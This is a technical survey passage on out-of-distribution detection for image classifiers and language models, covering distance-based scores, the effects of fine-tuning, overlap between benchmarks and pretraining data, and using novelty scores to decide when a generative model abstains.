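Shrinking alone may not be enough to make an unfamiliar input harder to detect either. Suppose familiar features have a standard deviation of 0.1 along a style direction and an unfamiliar input lies 1 unit from their mean. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1/0.01 = 100. If fine-tuning shrinks both the standard deviation and the input's difference from the mean tenfold, the squared distance is 0.01/0.0001, which is still 100. But detectors often add a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable. With a constant of 0.01, the same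 shrinking reduces the squared distance from 50 to about 1. A nearest-neighbour score doesn't rescale directions, so larger variation in other directions can hide the shrunken difference.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, make these conditions precise for networks trained on a single domain, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. They split each feature vector into a part that lies in the directions separating the classes and a remainder. Suppose the remainder has an average squared length of at most $\tau^2$ for both groups, and the two groups differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the class directions. Then the nearest-neighbour scores satisfy

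$$W_1\big(S_{k\text{NN}}^{\text{familiar}},\,S_{k\text{NN}}^{\text{unfamiliar}}\big)\le \varepsilon+4\tau^2$$

where $W_1$ is the average amount by which the scores of one group would have to move to match those of the other. They derive similar limits for MSP and for a Mahalanobis distance with an added constant.

AUROC depends only on the order of scores, so a small gap between them doesn't guarantee a poor AUROC. If every familiar input had a nearest-neighbour distance of 0.001 and every unfamiliar one had 0.002, the AUROC would be perfect. In the researchers' measurements on ordinarily trained networks, unfamiliar inputs had a larger remainder than familiar ones in 38 of 40 data splits, so training had not removed all of the signal. The theorem is better read as explaining how detection can fail than as predicting how often it does.

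Their experiments show the expected failure. In six of eight single-domain datasets, supervised training confined the features to about as many directions as there were classes. When they fine-tuned DINOv2 on a single domain, its features occupied fewer directions and FPR95 tended to rise. The frozen DINOv2 accepted only 1.1% of images from other domains but 81.2% of images from unseen classes in the same domain. The text experiments showed a similar split between new sources and new classes.

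*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) claims that supervised training on one domain inevitably discards all information about that domain. The proof assumes an idealised learner that keeps only what it needs to predict the labels. Yang and colleagues' weaker claim, that training tends to reduce this information, fits the measurements better.

### How fine-tuning can improve detection

Fine-tuning can also help detection through neural collapse, the formation of tight, well-separated class clusters seen in the earlier experiments. Suppose two familiar classes have means at 0 and 10 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 3, and an unfamiliar input lands at 5. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from either mean is 2.8. If fine-tuning reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and the input stays at 5, the squared distance rises to 100. Tighter classes don't help if the unfamiliar input moves into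 one of the clusters, which is likely when it differs only in style and the network has learned to ignore style. Whether fine-tuning helps or harms detection therefore depends largely on where it places unfamiliar inputs.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that stronger neural collapse is associated with better detection but worse transfer to new tasks. In a very small ViT, the more collapsed of two sets of features had a lower average detection error (83.2% vs. 90.9%) but a higher transfer error (63.5% vs. 52.6%). Detection was poor with both sets, so this result is stronger evidence of a trade-off than of a useful method.

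Fine-tuning can also improve a model's features for classes it wasn't fine-tuned on. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained classifiers on some of a dataset's classes and tested them on the rest. Accuracy on the absent classes fell by 15 to 40 points. But when the researchers ignored the final layer and assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean feature vector, accuracy on those classes rose. The damage was in the logits, which had become too high for the fine-tuning classes, and adding a constant to the other logits largely repaired it. This result held across learning rates with plain gradient descent, but badly chosen Adam settings degraded performance.

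Mai and colleagues measured how well the features separate classes, but not whether a detector can flag inputs from classes absent from the fine-tuning data. Their correction also needs a list of those absent classes, which an out-of-distribution detector doesn't have. But inflated logits for the fine-tuning classes would harm maximum softmax probability (MSP) without affecting distance scores, and Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern when they fine-tuned DINOv2.

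*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) tests most directly whether limiting distortion improves detection. Trivedi et al. adapted pretrained ResNet-50s to three tasks and measured how well the adapted models detected noise, textures, scenes and street numbers. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with the similarity between adapted and pretrained features in brackets, where 1 means unchanged.

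| Familiar data | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.1 (1.00) | 100.0 (0.68) | 65.1 (0.79) |
| DomainNet sketches | 86.8 (1.00) | 88.4 (0.61) | 90.2 (0.92) |
| Living-17 | 99.1 (1.00) | 97.9 (0.78) | 99.2 (0.99) |

LP-FT was best by a small margin on two tasks, but on CIFAR-10 the method that changed the features most was far ahead. Its perfect score across seven out-of-distribution datasets is surprising, so the exact size of its lead may be unreliable.

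In a variation on the CIFAR-10 test, Trivedi and colleagues trained the linear probe on features they had shifted slightly to make its predictions less certain. This raised the probe's AUROC from 62.1% to 90.3% without changing the backbone. Fine-tuning from the new probe gave an AUROC of 95.6%, compared with 65.1% from the ordinary one, and changed the features by almost the same amount (a similarity of 0.78 against 0.79). Most of the difference in detection on this task therefore came from how they trained the final layer, which a theory of feature distortion alone does not explain.

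## Benchmark checks: overlap with pretraining data and the errors that remain

Pretraining data may already include the classes that count as out-of-distribution in a test. The test is still valid, because whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the task. But a gain that depends on pretraining on those classes may not carry over to inputs that pretraining didn't cover, such as a new kind of factory defect.

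### A jump on ImageNet-OOD

One sign of overlap comes from Li and colleagues' survey of 54 public image models, which covers nine architectures and six pretraining set-ups. They compared each model's ImageNet accuracy with the AUROC of its maximum softmax probability (MSP) on the ImageNet-OOD test set. AUROC rises almost linearly with accuracy until accuracy reaches about 75%. Above that, equally accurate models can differ widely in AUROC, which jumps for the ViTs and ConvNeXts pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

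The ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21k, so these models were trained on labeled examples of the "unfamiliar" classes, probably including many of the test images. Because ImageNet-21k supplies both this overlap and the broader training, the survey can't separate their effects.

The overlap is a side effect of the benchmark's careful design. To build a test in which only the classes change, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) took the images for *ImageNet-OOD* from the larger collection that includes ImageNet. They removed ImageNet's own classes, their broader categories and subcategories, and all living things, which the category tree handles inconsistently ("herbivore" is not listed above "cattle"). They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from ImageNet's and six hours removing mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

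A shared source matters because a detector can otherwise score well by picking up differences in image quality, which it can do without any training. Yang and colleagues showed this by testing detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has no familiar data, so a sound detector should score 50% on it. The detectors flagged blurred ImageNet images as unfamiliar and rated noisy ones as more familiar than clean ones, but they scored about 50% on ImageNet-OOD.

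MSP averaged 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD across 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, and the best of nine scores reached 80.7%. On OpenImage-O, which comes from another source, the best score was 90.1%, compared with 84.6% for MSP.

### The CIFAR results

The same question applies to the 96% that Fort and colleagues reported for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Their ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which almost certainly covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes, including cats, frogs and trucks. Fort and colleagues report no check for overlap. When they describe trying the test themselves, they compare people's familiarity with these classes to what a large transformer gains from broad pretraining.

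Overlap can't fully explain the ViT's lead, because the smaller BiT ResNet had the same pretraining data and scored below the earlier record. It could still explain part of it if some architectures retain more of what they learn about the extra classes. The DNA test avoids this overlap, but its pretraining was small and specialised.

The CIFAR labels also limit the score. The CIFAR-10 images that the ViT scored as most similar to CIFAR-100 included a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Foxes and kangaroos are CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector correctly accepted both. Other errors involved vans, which appear under "automobile" in CIFAR-10 and under "bus" in CIFAR-100.

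### A direct test of familiar outliers

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, deliberately tested overlap with pretraining data. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, trained linear probes on other datasets and used held-out ImageNet images as the out-of-distribution data. The networks had already trained on other images from the same classes.

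The table gives the AUROC of MSP in per cent for ResNet-50s, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. ImageNet-30 contains classes from the pretraining data. The researchers used iNaturalist and SUN for comparison because both datasets also consist of ordinary photographs but are meant to contain no ImageNet classes. BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2 are self-supervised methods.

| Pretraining | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist | SUN |
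|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 95.8 | 87.3 | 89.9 |
| BYOL | 86.0 | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| SwAV | 81.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| MoCo v2 | 69.4 | 73.8 | 78.7 |

The network pretrained with labels detected the covered classes 6 to 8 points better than the uncovered ones, whereas SwAV and MoCo v2 detected the covered classes worse. Overlap can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on the pretraining method. The comparison is imperfect because the three test sets differ in content and SUN contains some ImageNet classes.

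Miyai and colleagues argue that supervised pretraining gathers each class into a cluster, so a whole unfamiliar class tends to stay outside the regions that the probe assigns to familiar classes. Self-supervised pretraining, they argue, scatters the unfamiliar class, so some of its images land inside those regions. They illustrate this with a drawing rather than a measurement.

The proposed remedy is to ignore the probe and use the nearest-neighbour score on the frozen features. For MoCo v2, this raised the AUROC on ImageNet-30 from 69.4% to 100.0%. Much of that result could come from image quality, since the CIFAR-10 images were blurred by being enlarged from 32 pixels to 224, while the ImageNet images were sharp. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 and were equally blurred, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC fell to between 77% and 84% across the four networks, below that of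 MSP in every case.

Caltech-101 gives a fairer comparison because its photographs have normal resolution. With a different set of ImageNet classes as the unfamiliar data, MSP scored 97.5% after supervised pretraining and 85.4% after MoCo v2. The nearest-neighbour score gave 97.9% and 96.4%, respectively. So the self-supervised features contained most of the information needed to detect the unfamiliar classes, but the probe's confidence didn't reflect it.

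Fine-tuning all the weights on CIFAR-10 narrowed the gap on ImageNet-30 between supervised pretraining and MoCo v2 from 26 points to 4. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to the network forgetting the ImageNet classes. But MoCo v2's score rose to 93.0%, so any forgetting didn't hurt its detection.

With a linear probe, CLIP scored only 61.1% on ImageNet-30 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to overlap too, because they assume that CLIP's 400 million web images cover most natural photographs. Under that assumption, the experiment has no uncovered photographs for comparison, so it can't show whether overlap caused the low score.

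### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

Benchmarks also have the opposite problem: some images labelled unfamiliar contain familiar objects. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Test set | Images with a familiar object (%) |
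|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| Galil's benchmark | 38.2 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Sometimes a whole class is familiar. For example, Places includes "hayfield" and ImageNet includes "hay". In other cases, the familiar object is in the background. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which ImageNet does include. A ViT confidently recognised the oranges, which the benchmark counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a success.

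These errors can hide part of the benefit of pretraining, because a better model recognises more of the in-distribution objects in images labelled out-of-distribution, and those correct recognitions are scored as mistakes. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Places sample, a ViT's FPR95 fell by 19.6 points with MSP and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis distance.

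Contamination also changes what counts as a good score. A perfect detector would accept 95% of the images that contain a familiar object and none of the others. Since 59.5% of Places images contain a familiar object, its FPR95 there would be about 57% (0.95 × 59.5%). The FPR95 values reported in earlier sections are lower, at 44.7% for CLIP with Maximum Concept Matching and 42.8% for a frozen DINOv2, so both detectors probably reject many images that contain familiar objects. A lower figure on Places could therefore mean better detection of unfamiliar scenes or worse recognition of familiar objects.

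Class overlap may distort Galil's test most at its hardest levels. The test sorts the unfamiliar classes by how confident each model is about them, and it includes "orange tree", although ImageNet has the class "orange". Classes like this probably end up in the hardest groups, where a strong model loses points for correctly recognizing a familiar object.

As a replacement, the researchers created NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which contains 5,879 images and excludes unclear cases. Its 64 classes come mainly from wildlife photographs, with some foods, scenes and household objects, and only one class comes from ImageNet-21k's images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 paper, describes both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD as test sets.

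### NINCO classes inside and outside ImageNet-21k

NINCO allows a more direct check of overlap, because some of its classes also exist in ImageNet-21k and some don't. Bitterwolf and colleagues report results for each group, using models with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The next table shows how much pretraining reduced the average FPR95, in points, for seven pairs of models. A negative number means pretraining made detection worse.

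| Model | MSP, classes not in 21k | MSP, classes in 21k | Mahalanobis, not in 21k | Mahalanobis, in 21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 13.5 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| SwinV2 | 6.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| DeiT3, 384 pixels | −2.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| DeiT3, 224 pixels | 1.3 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 12.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| BiT | 4.5 | 12.1 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 3.5 | −1.1 |
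| Mean | 7.1 | 13.9 | 21.2 | 13.5 |

With MSP, pretraining helped more on the classes covered by ImageNet-21k in all seven pairs, and on average about twice as much. With the Mahalanobis distance, it helped more on the uncovered classes in six of the seven pairs. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the groups overall. Their conclusion seems right for the Mahalanobis distance, but the consistent gap for MSP suggests that overlap inflates some of the gains with MSP.

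The comparison is rough because one group has nine classes and the other has 55, and the classes differ in difficulty. It is still the best evidence here that pretraining improves features for classes it didn't cover. A cleaner experiment would pretrain the same network twice, once with the unfamiliar classes and once without them, but none of these studies did that.

A detector can miss an out-of-distribution class even if its model saw that class in pretraining. Fur seals are out-of-distribution for ImageNet, which has a sea lion class but no fur seal class. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and 6% as sea lions. Yet the best detector in the study, a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, accepted 98% of them as in-distribution. Either fine-tuning removed the distinction or the Mahalanobis distance used for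 detection gave it too little weight.

### Splitting the remaining error

Li and colleagues separate these two possibilities by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A detector would not normally have the unfamiliar images during training. They test the oracle on held-out images and use its AUROC, $A_{\text{oracle}}$, as a proxy for the best AUROC that any score based on those features could achieve.

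They then look for the directions in feature space that matter. They apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to both groups together. They keep the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gives the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC, $A_{\text{selected}}$. The error of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on all the features splits into three parts:

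$$1-A_{\text{Maha}}=\underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the ordinary distance scores 80%, the distance on selected directions 92% and the oracle 95%. Of the 20 points of error, five come from features that are the same for both groups, 12 from irrelevant features that outweigh the useful ones, and three from other causes.

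For four networks trained only on ImageNet, selecting directions improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. For the two ViTs among them, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But a developer needs the unfamiliar data to make this selection, and the 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

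Larger models reduced both kinds of error but didn't eliminate either. The largest DINOv2 still had over 5% indistinguishable error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six ordinary scores remained well below the oracle. With MSP, this DINOv2 model's FPR95 was 56.2%, compared with 83.2% for a ResNet-18. Using the maximum logit instead lowered it to 44.8%, so part of the 56.2% comes from the choice of score. The 5% and 56.2% can't be compared directly because the first is derived from an AUROC and the second is an FPR95.

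Lack of exposure probably doesn't explain DINOv2's remaining error, because its curated training images probably included many like those in ImageNet-OOD.

Li and colleagues call the oracle's 5% error irreducible, which is too strong because a different score could do better. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary. If the familiar features formed a ball and the unfamiliar ones a shell around it, the oracle would do little better than guessing, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The oracle's error is still a useful estimate of how much the features overlap.

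### Uncertainty about a label

Their more basic objection to MSP and similar scores is that a classifier's confidence measures how strongly it favors one known label over the others, which can be high or low whether or not the input is familiar.

A familiar image can have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, so a good classifier should divide its probability among those classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs. Scores based on the classifier's outputs distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

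A classifier can also label an unfamiliar image confidently. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks labelled many photographs of dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. It had learned features that separate trucks from cars, and dogs happened to fall on the truck side. Distance scores can fail for a similar reason. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 53.7%.

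Li and colleagues' ImageNet example of overconfidence on unfamiliar images is weaker. Confidence scores were no better than guessing on the "striped" class of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that this class often shows zebras. "Zebra" is an ImageNet class, so some of the confident answers were correct.

Li and colleagues disagree with a common reply, that a detector should use the model's uncertainty about its own weights, for example by checking whether several trained networks disagree. They argue that this uncertainty shrinks as the familiar data grow, and that with unlimited familiar data it would disappear even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, such a detector got worse as the training set grew, until it was close to an ordinary classifier.

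### What pretrained features change

This argument is strongest for a classifier trained only on the familiar classes, because its training doesn't require it to learn what separates a dog from a truck. A pretrained backbone has also learned from many other things, so its features can capture that difference even when the task doesn't need it. The frozen DINOv3 results support this. The large model's detectors did well on NINCO without any class labels, so they can't have been measuring uncertainty about a label instead of novelty.

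Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, and that including examples similar to the unfamiliar data "softens the misspecification". Another of their experiments suggests a limit to that help. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unfamiliar" class made of cups and skyscrapers. The classifier assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The network was small and had only two example classes, so the experiment doesn't show how far the benefit of pretraining on thousands of classes would extend.

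Better features also don't show which differences matter for detection. Suppose the familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unfamiliar data have mean 2 and the same variance. Distance from the familiar mean gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Scoring lower numbers as more familiar gives 92.1%, even though that score describes the familiar data badly. Li and colleagues use an example like this to argue that modelling the familiar data well is not the same as detecting unfamiliar data.

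But if the unfamiliar mean were −2, the one-sided score would fall to 7.9%, while the distance score would stay at 85.5%. A distance score is therefore a reasonable choice when a developer doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will be like, although a detector designed for a known kind of input can do better.

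## Generative language models: detecting unfamiliar prompts and deciding when to abstain

Most of the models discussed so far choose one label from a fixed list. A generative language model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each token from about a hundred times as many options as a typical classifier has. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) points out that this rules out the usual class-based detectors, because written text has no classes whose means could be used to compute a Mahalanobis distance.

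It is also harder to say what counts as familiar. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that the training data are so large that nobody can say precisely what they leave out. "Familiar" is easier to define for a specific application, so most of the experiments below treat the texts of one task as the familiar data.

### Why probability is a poor sign of novelty

The probability a language model gives a text is an unreliable measure of novelty because it is the product of the token probabilities, so longer texts tend to score lower. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻²⁰, while 300 tokens with a probability of 0.2 each give about 10⁻²¹⁰, even though each token in the longer text was easier to predict.

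Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found this problem in Llama 2 in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. They used posts from 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data and the much shorter film reviews of SST-2 as the unfamiliar data. Using probability as the measure of familiarity gave an AUROC of 0.8%, meaning that almost every review received a higher probability than almost every post.

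Perplexity averages over tokens, which removes the effect of length, but it can still fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a summarisation model on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries, and then tested it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The perplexity of the summaries separated the two sources with an AUROC of 42.4%, which is below chance, so the model tended to be more confident about its summaries of the unfamiliar articles. One common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can be easy to predict but is useless as a summary.

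### Distances for inputs and outputs

Ren and colleagues replaced perplexity with a distance. Their model has an encoder, which processes the article, and a decoder, which writes the summary. They average the encoder's final-layer features over the article's tokens to get one vector $z$. They then fit one Gaussian to the vectors of 10,000 XSum articles and another to those of 10,000 general web documents. As in the relative Mahalanobis score described earlier, the measure of unfamiliarity is the difference between two squared distances:

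$$U_{\text{rel}}(x)=d(z)-d_0(z)$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the news articles and $d_0$ is the distance from the web documents. An input with distances of 900 and 700 scores 200, so it is closer to general web text than to BBC news. An input with distances of 1,200 and 1,250 scores −50 and passes, although it is far from both. The subtraction cancels the distance an input has from both sets, so the score can miss an input that resembles neither.

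The same calculation works on the decoder's features for the finished summary. The task Gaussian is then fitted to features from human-written summaries, and the background Gaussian to features from the model's own summaries of web documents, which are likely to contain the errors the model makes on unfamiliar text. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with XSum as the familiar data.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Relative distance, input | Relative distance, output |
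|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4 | 82.8 | 95.8 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 66.5 | 93.0 | 96.2 |
| Reddit stories | 90.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Forum threads | 80.0 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Casual dialogues | 85.1 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

Other news articles are the near shift here, and they are where the output features help most.

For English–French translation, the input distance had an AUROC between 79.8% and 96.9% on eight of nine test sets. On the ninth, a set of legal texts, it was 38.9%. The legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them well. The low AUROC is a detection failure only if every sentence from a new collection should count as unfamiliar.

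### LLaMA before and after fine-tuning

The summarisation and translation models were small by current standards. Liu and colleagues used far larger LLaMA models in the tests described earlier, but they still tested classification, with the model writing the class name. They also compared the distance scores with scores based on the probabilities of the class names.

Without fine-tuning, only the distances were reliable. When newsgroup posts were the familiar data, both distances were nearly perfect, while the AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranged from 44% to 62%. A model that hasn't learned the task often fails to produce a class name, so the probabilities of those names carry little information.

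On the harder tests with new intents, the smallest model wrongly accepted 14.7% of unfamiliar banking requests and 4.9% of unfamiliar travel requests after fine-tuning. Both error rates were lower than the frozen 65-billion-parameter model's, so fine-tuning reduced these errors more than a ninefold increase in size did.

The detector needs little labelled data if it uses the angle between feature vectors. After fine-tuning on one example per class, the angle-based score reached 99.1% on the newsgroup test and about 91% on the two intent tests. The Mahalanobis distance scored 50% because one example per class is too few to estimate a covariance. Compressing the frozen 7-billion-parameter model's weights to 8 bits lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 99.1% to 95.5% when SST-2 was the familiar data.

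### The pretrained model as a reference

Probability can work as a novelty score if the detector compares it with the right reference. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the distribution of familiar text and $p_{\text{out}}$ that of unfamiliar text. Let $A$ be the set of texts for which $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)\le c$, and suppose a detector accepts exactly these. Any rival that accepts the same share of familiar text has some other set $B$. The parts that $A$ and $B$ don't share then contain equal amounts of familiar text, so

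$$p_{\text{out}}(B\setminus A)\;\ge\;c\,p_{\text{in}}(B\setminus A)\;=\;c\,p_{\text{in}}(A\setminus B)\;\ge\;p_{\text{out}}(A\setminus B)$$

The rival lets in at least as much unfamiliar text, which makes the ratio the best possible score.

In practice nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$. Using probability alone amounts to assuming that it is uniform, so that gibberish is as likely to arrive as English. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues assume instead that unfamiliar text is ordinary language and use the pretrained model $p_\theta$ to represent it. The same model after fine-tuning on the familiar data, $p_{\theta'}$, stands in for $p_{\text{in}}$:

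$$U_{\text{LR}}(x)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}=\sum_t\log\frac{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\theta'}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Tokens that the base and fine-tuned models predict equally well add nothing to the score, so text length matters much less. If fine-tuning on legal documents raises a legal term's probability from 0.02 to 0.2, that term lowers the score by 2.3, which makes the text look more familiar to the fine-tuned model.

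The pretrained model has also learned from text like the familiar data, but the ratio can still rank texts correctly. If $p_\theta=a\,p_{\text{in}}+(1-a)\,p_{\text{out}}$, then $p_\theta/p_{\text{in}}=a+(1-a)\,p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$, which puts texts in the same order as the ideal ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$. How well this works depends on how closely the rest of $p_\theta$ resembles the unfamiliar text the model receives.

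The table gives AUROC in per cent for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Familiar against unfamiliar | Probability alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups against film reviews | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| CLINC150 against out-of-scope requests | 82.1 | 91.7 |
| SNIPS against two held-out intents | 91.2 | 99.3 |
| Enron emails against spam | 72.1 | 99.1 |
| Text messages against spam | 96.0 | 86.6 |

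Text messages are the exception because spam messages often contain deliberate misspellings. The pretrained model also assigns such text a low probability, so the assumption that unfamiliar text is ordinary language does not hold. Fine-tuning the reference model on examples of spam, a form of outlier exposure, raised the AUROC to 100.0%.

The method uses no class labels, and on CLINC150 it still scores lower than a detector that does. In the researchers' rerun, Podolskiy and colleagues' label-based detector scored 98.2%, while the ratio scored 91.5% even with the larger, 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

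Short questions are harder to classify. In a test of MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, mathematics problems counted as familiar and general yes-or-no questions as unfamiliar. The ratio for the question alone scored 13.0%, far below chance. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore let the model answer first. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered "30". The ratio for the answer alone scored 61.4%, and the ratio for the answer given the question scored 75.1%.

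The researchers recommend scoring the answer alone, because its AUROC was above 50% in every test, while each of the other versions sometimes fell below that. The ratio for the answer given the question was better at distinguishing this set of mathematics problems from all three collections of unfamiliar questions, but its AUROC fell to between 0.5% and 39.2% with a law model. Every version requires the system to generate an answer before it can decide whether to withhold it.

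### A gate before generation

Barkley and colleagues propose checking the prompt before the model writes anything. A language model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results, a stage called prefill that already produces the features a detector needs. The check averages these features over the prompt's tokens and applies ReSCOPED, the small diffusion-based detector described earlier. If the score is too unusual, the system can refuse the request or pass it to a fallback.

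The check adds about 5.4 milliseconds when run with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on one consumer graphics card, and it requires no extra computation by the language model.

Barkley and colleagues illustrate the gate with short user requests from CLINC150 and a threshold that 99% of familiar requests pass. They recompute the score after every token. The familiar request's score drops below the threshold as more of the request arrives, while the out-of-scope request's score stays above it for most of the request's length. Early scores are unstable because they average only a few tokens, whereas the detector was trained on complete requests. A system that acted on the opening words would therefore reject some familiar requests.

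Long prompts could cause the opposite problem, since an odd 20-token instruction in a 2,000-token prompt contributes only 1% of the average. Barkley and colleagues suggest that the gate could also monitor text during generation, but they don't test this or check whether rejected prompts would have led to wrong answers.

### Does novelty predict mistakes?

Deciding when a system should ask for help requires predicting when its answer is likely to be wrong, and even perfect novelty detection may be of limited use for that. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are unfamiliar, and a model gets 40% of those wrong but only 10% of the others, for a total of 130 errors. Rejecting all 100 unfamiliar prompts prevents 40 errors but also discards 60 correct answers. The error rate on the answered prompts falls only from 13% to 10%.

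To test this link, Ren and colleagues had human judges rate 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale of one to five. The table gives Kendall's τ between each score and the ratings. τ is 1 if the score puts every pair of summaries in the right order and about 0 if the order is random.

| Score | XSum only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
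| Check that the summary follows from the article | 0.337 | 0.381 |
| Perplexity and distances combined | 0.235 | 0.422 |

Novelty is almost useless for spotting bad summaries within the familiar collection, but it is the best single score when the collections are mixed, probably because it identifies whole groups of texts that the model summarises badly. Perplexity has the opposite weakness. Its correlation with summary quality falls to 0.068 on casual dialogues, so the two scores complement each other.

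Ren and colleagues combined the distance with perplexity, either by regression or by adding each summary's percentile ranks on the two measures. They then withheld the worst-scoring summaries and measured the average rating of the rest. The combined scores gave the highest average at almost every rate of abstention. The system rejected Reddit stories and dialogues first, and began rejecting XSum, CNN and Daily Mail articles only once it was abstaining on more than 30% of inputs. In translation, the distance alone was better than perplexity only when the system abstained on more than 65% of sentences.

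Darrin and colleagues found that a detector can be better at recognizing unfamiliar text but worse as a filter for translation quality. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares the output with a human translation, and set each detector's threshold to reject about 20% of familiar sentences. The domain tests used unfamiliar text from fields such as medicine and law, and the language tests gave a model a related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. Their own score compares the model's token probabilities at each step with a uniform distribution.

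| Filter | Domain: AUROC (%) | Domain: BLEU after filtering | Language: AUROC (%) | Language: BLEU after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.2 | – | 50.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78 | 45.4 | 92 | 55.3 |
| Average token log-probability | 73 | 50.9 | 78 | 59.7 |
| Darrin and colleagues' score | 85 | 48.0 | 95 | 61.6 |

In the domain tests, filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed 63% of the unfamiliar sentences but slightly lowered average quality. The model had translated those sentences nearly as well as familiar ones (43.3 BLEU against 46.9), so rejecting them didn't help. Filtering by novelty worked better when inputs were in the wrong language, where quality before filtering was only 18.3 BLEU. The benefit of rejecting unfamiliar inputs depends mostly on how badly the model handles them.

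Later tests on question answering and longer outputs are less favourable. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 46 scores identified hallucinations, meaning statements unsupported by the supplied text or by what the model should know. The tests covered four tasks and three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The ordinary and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model.

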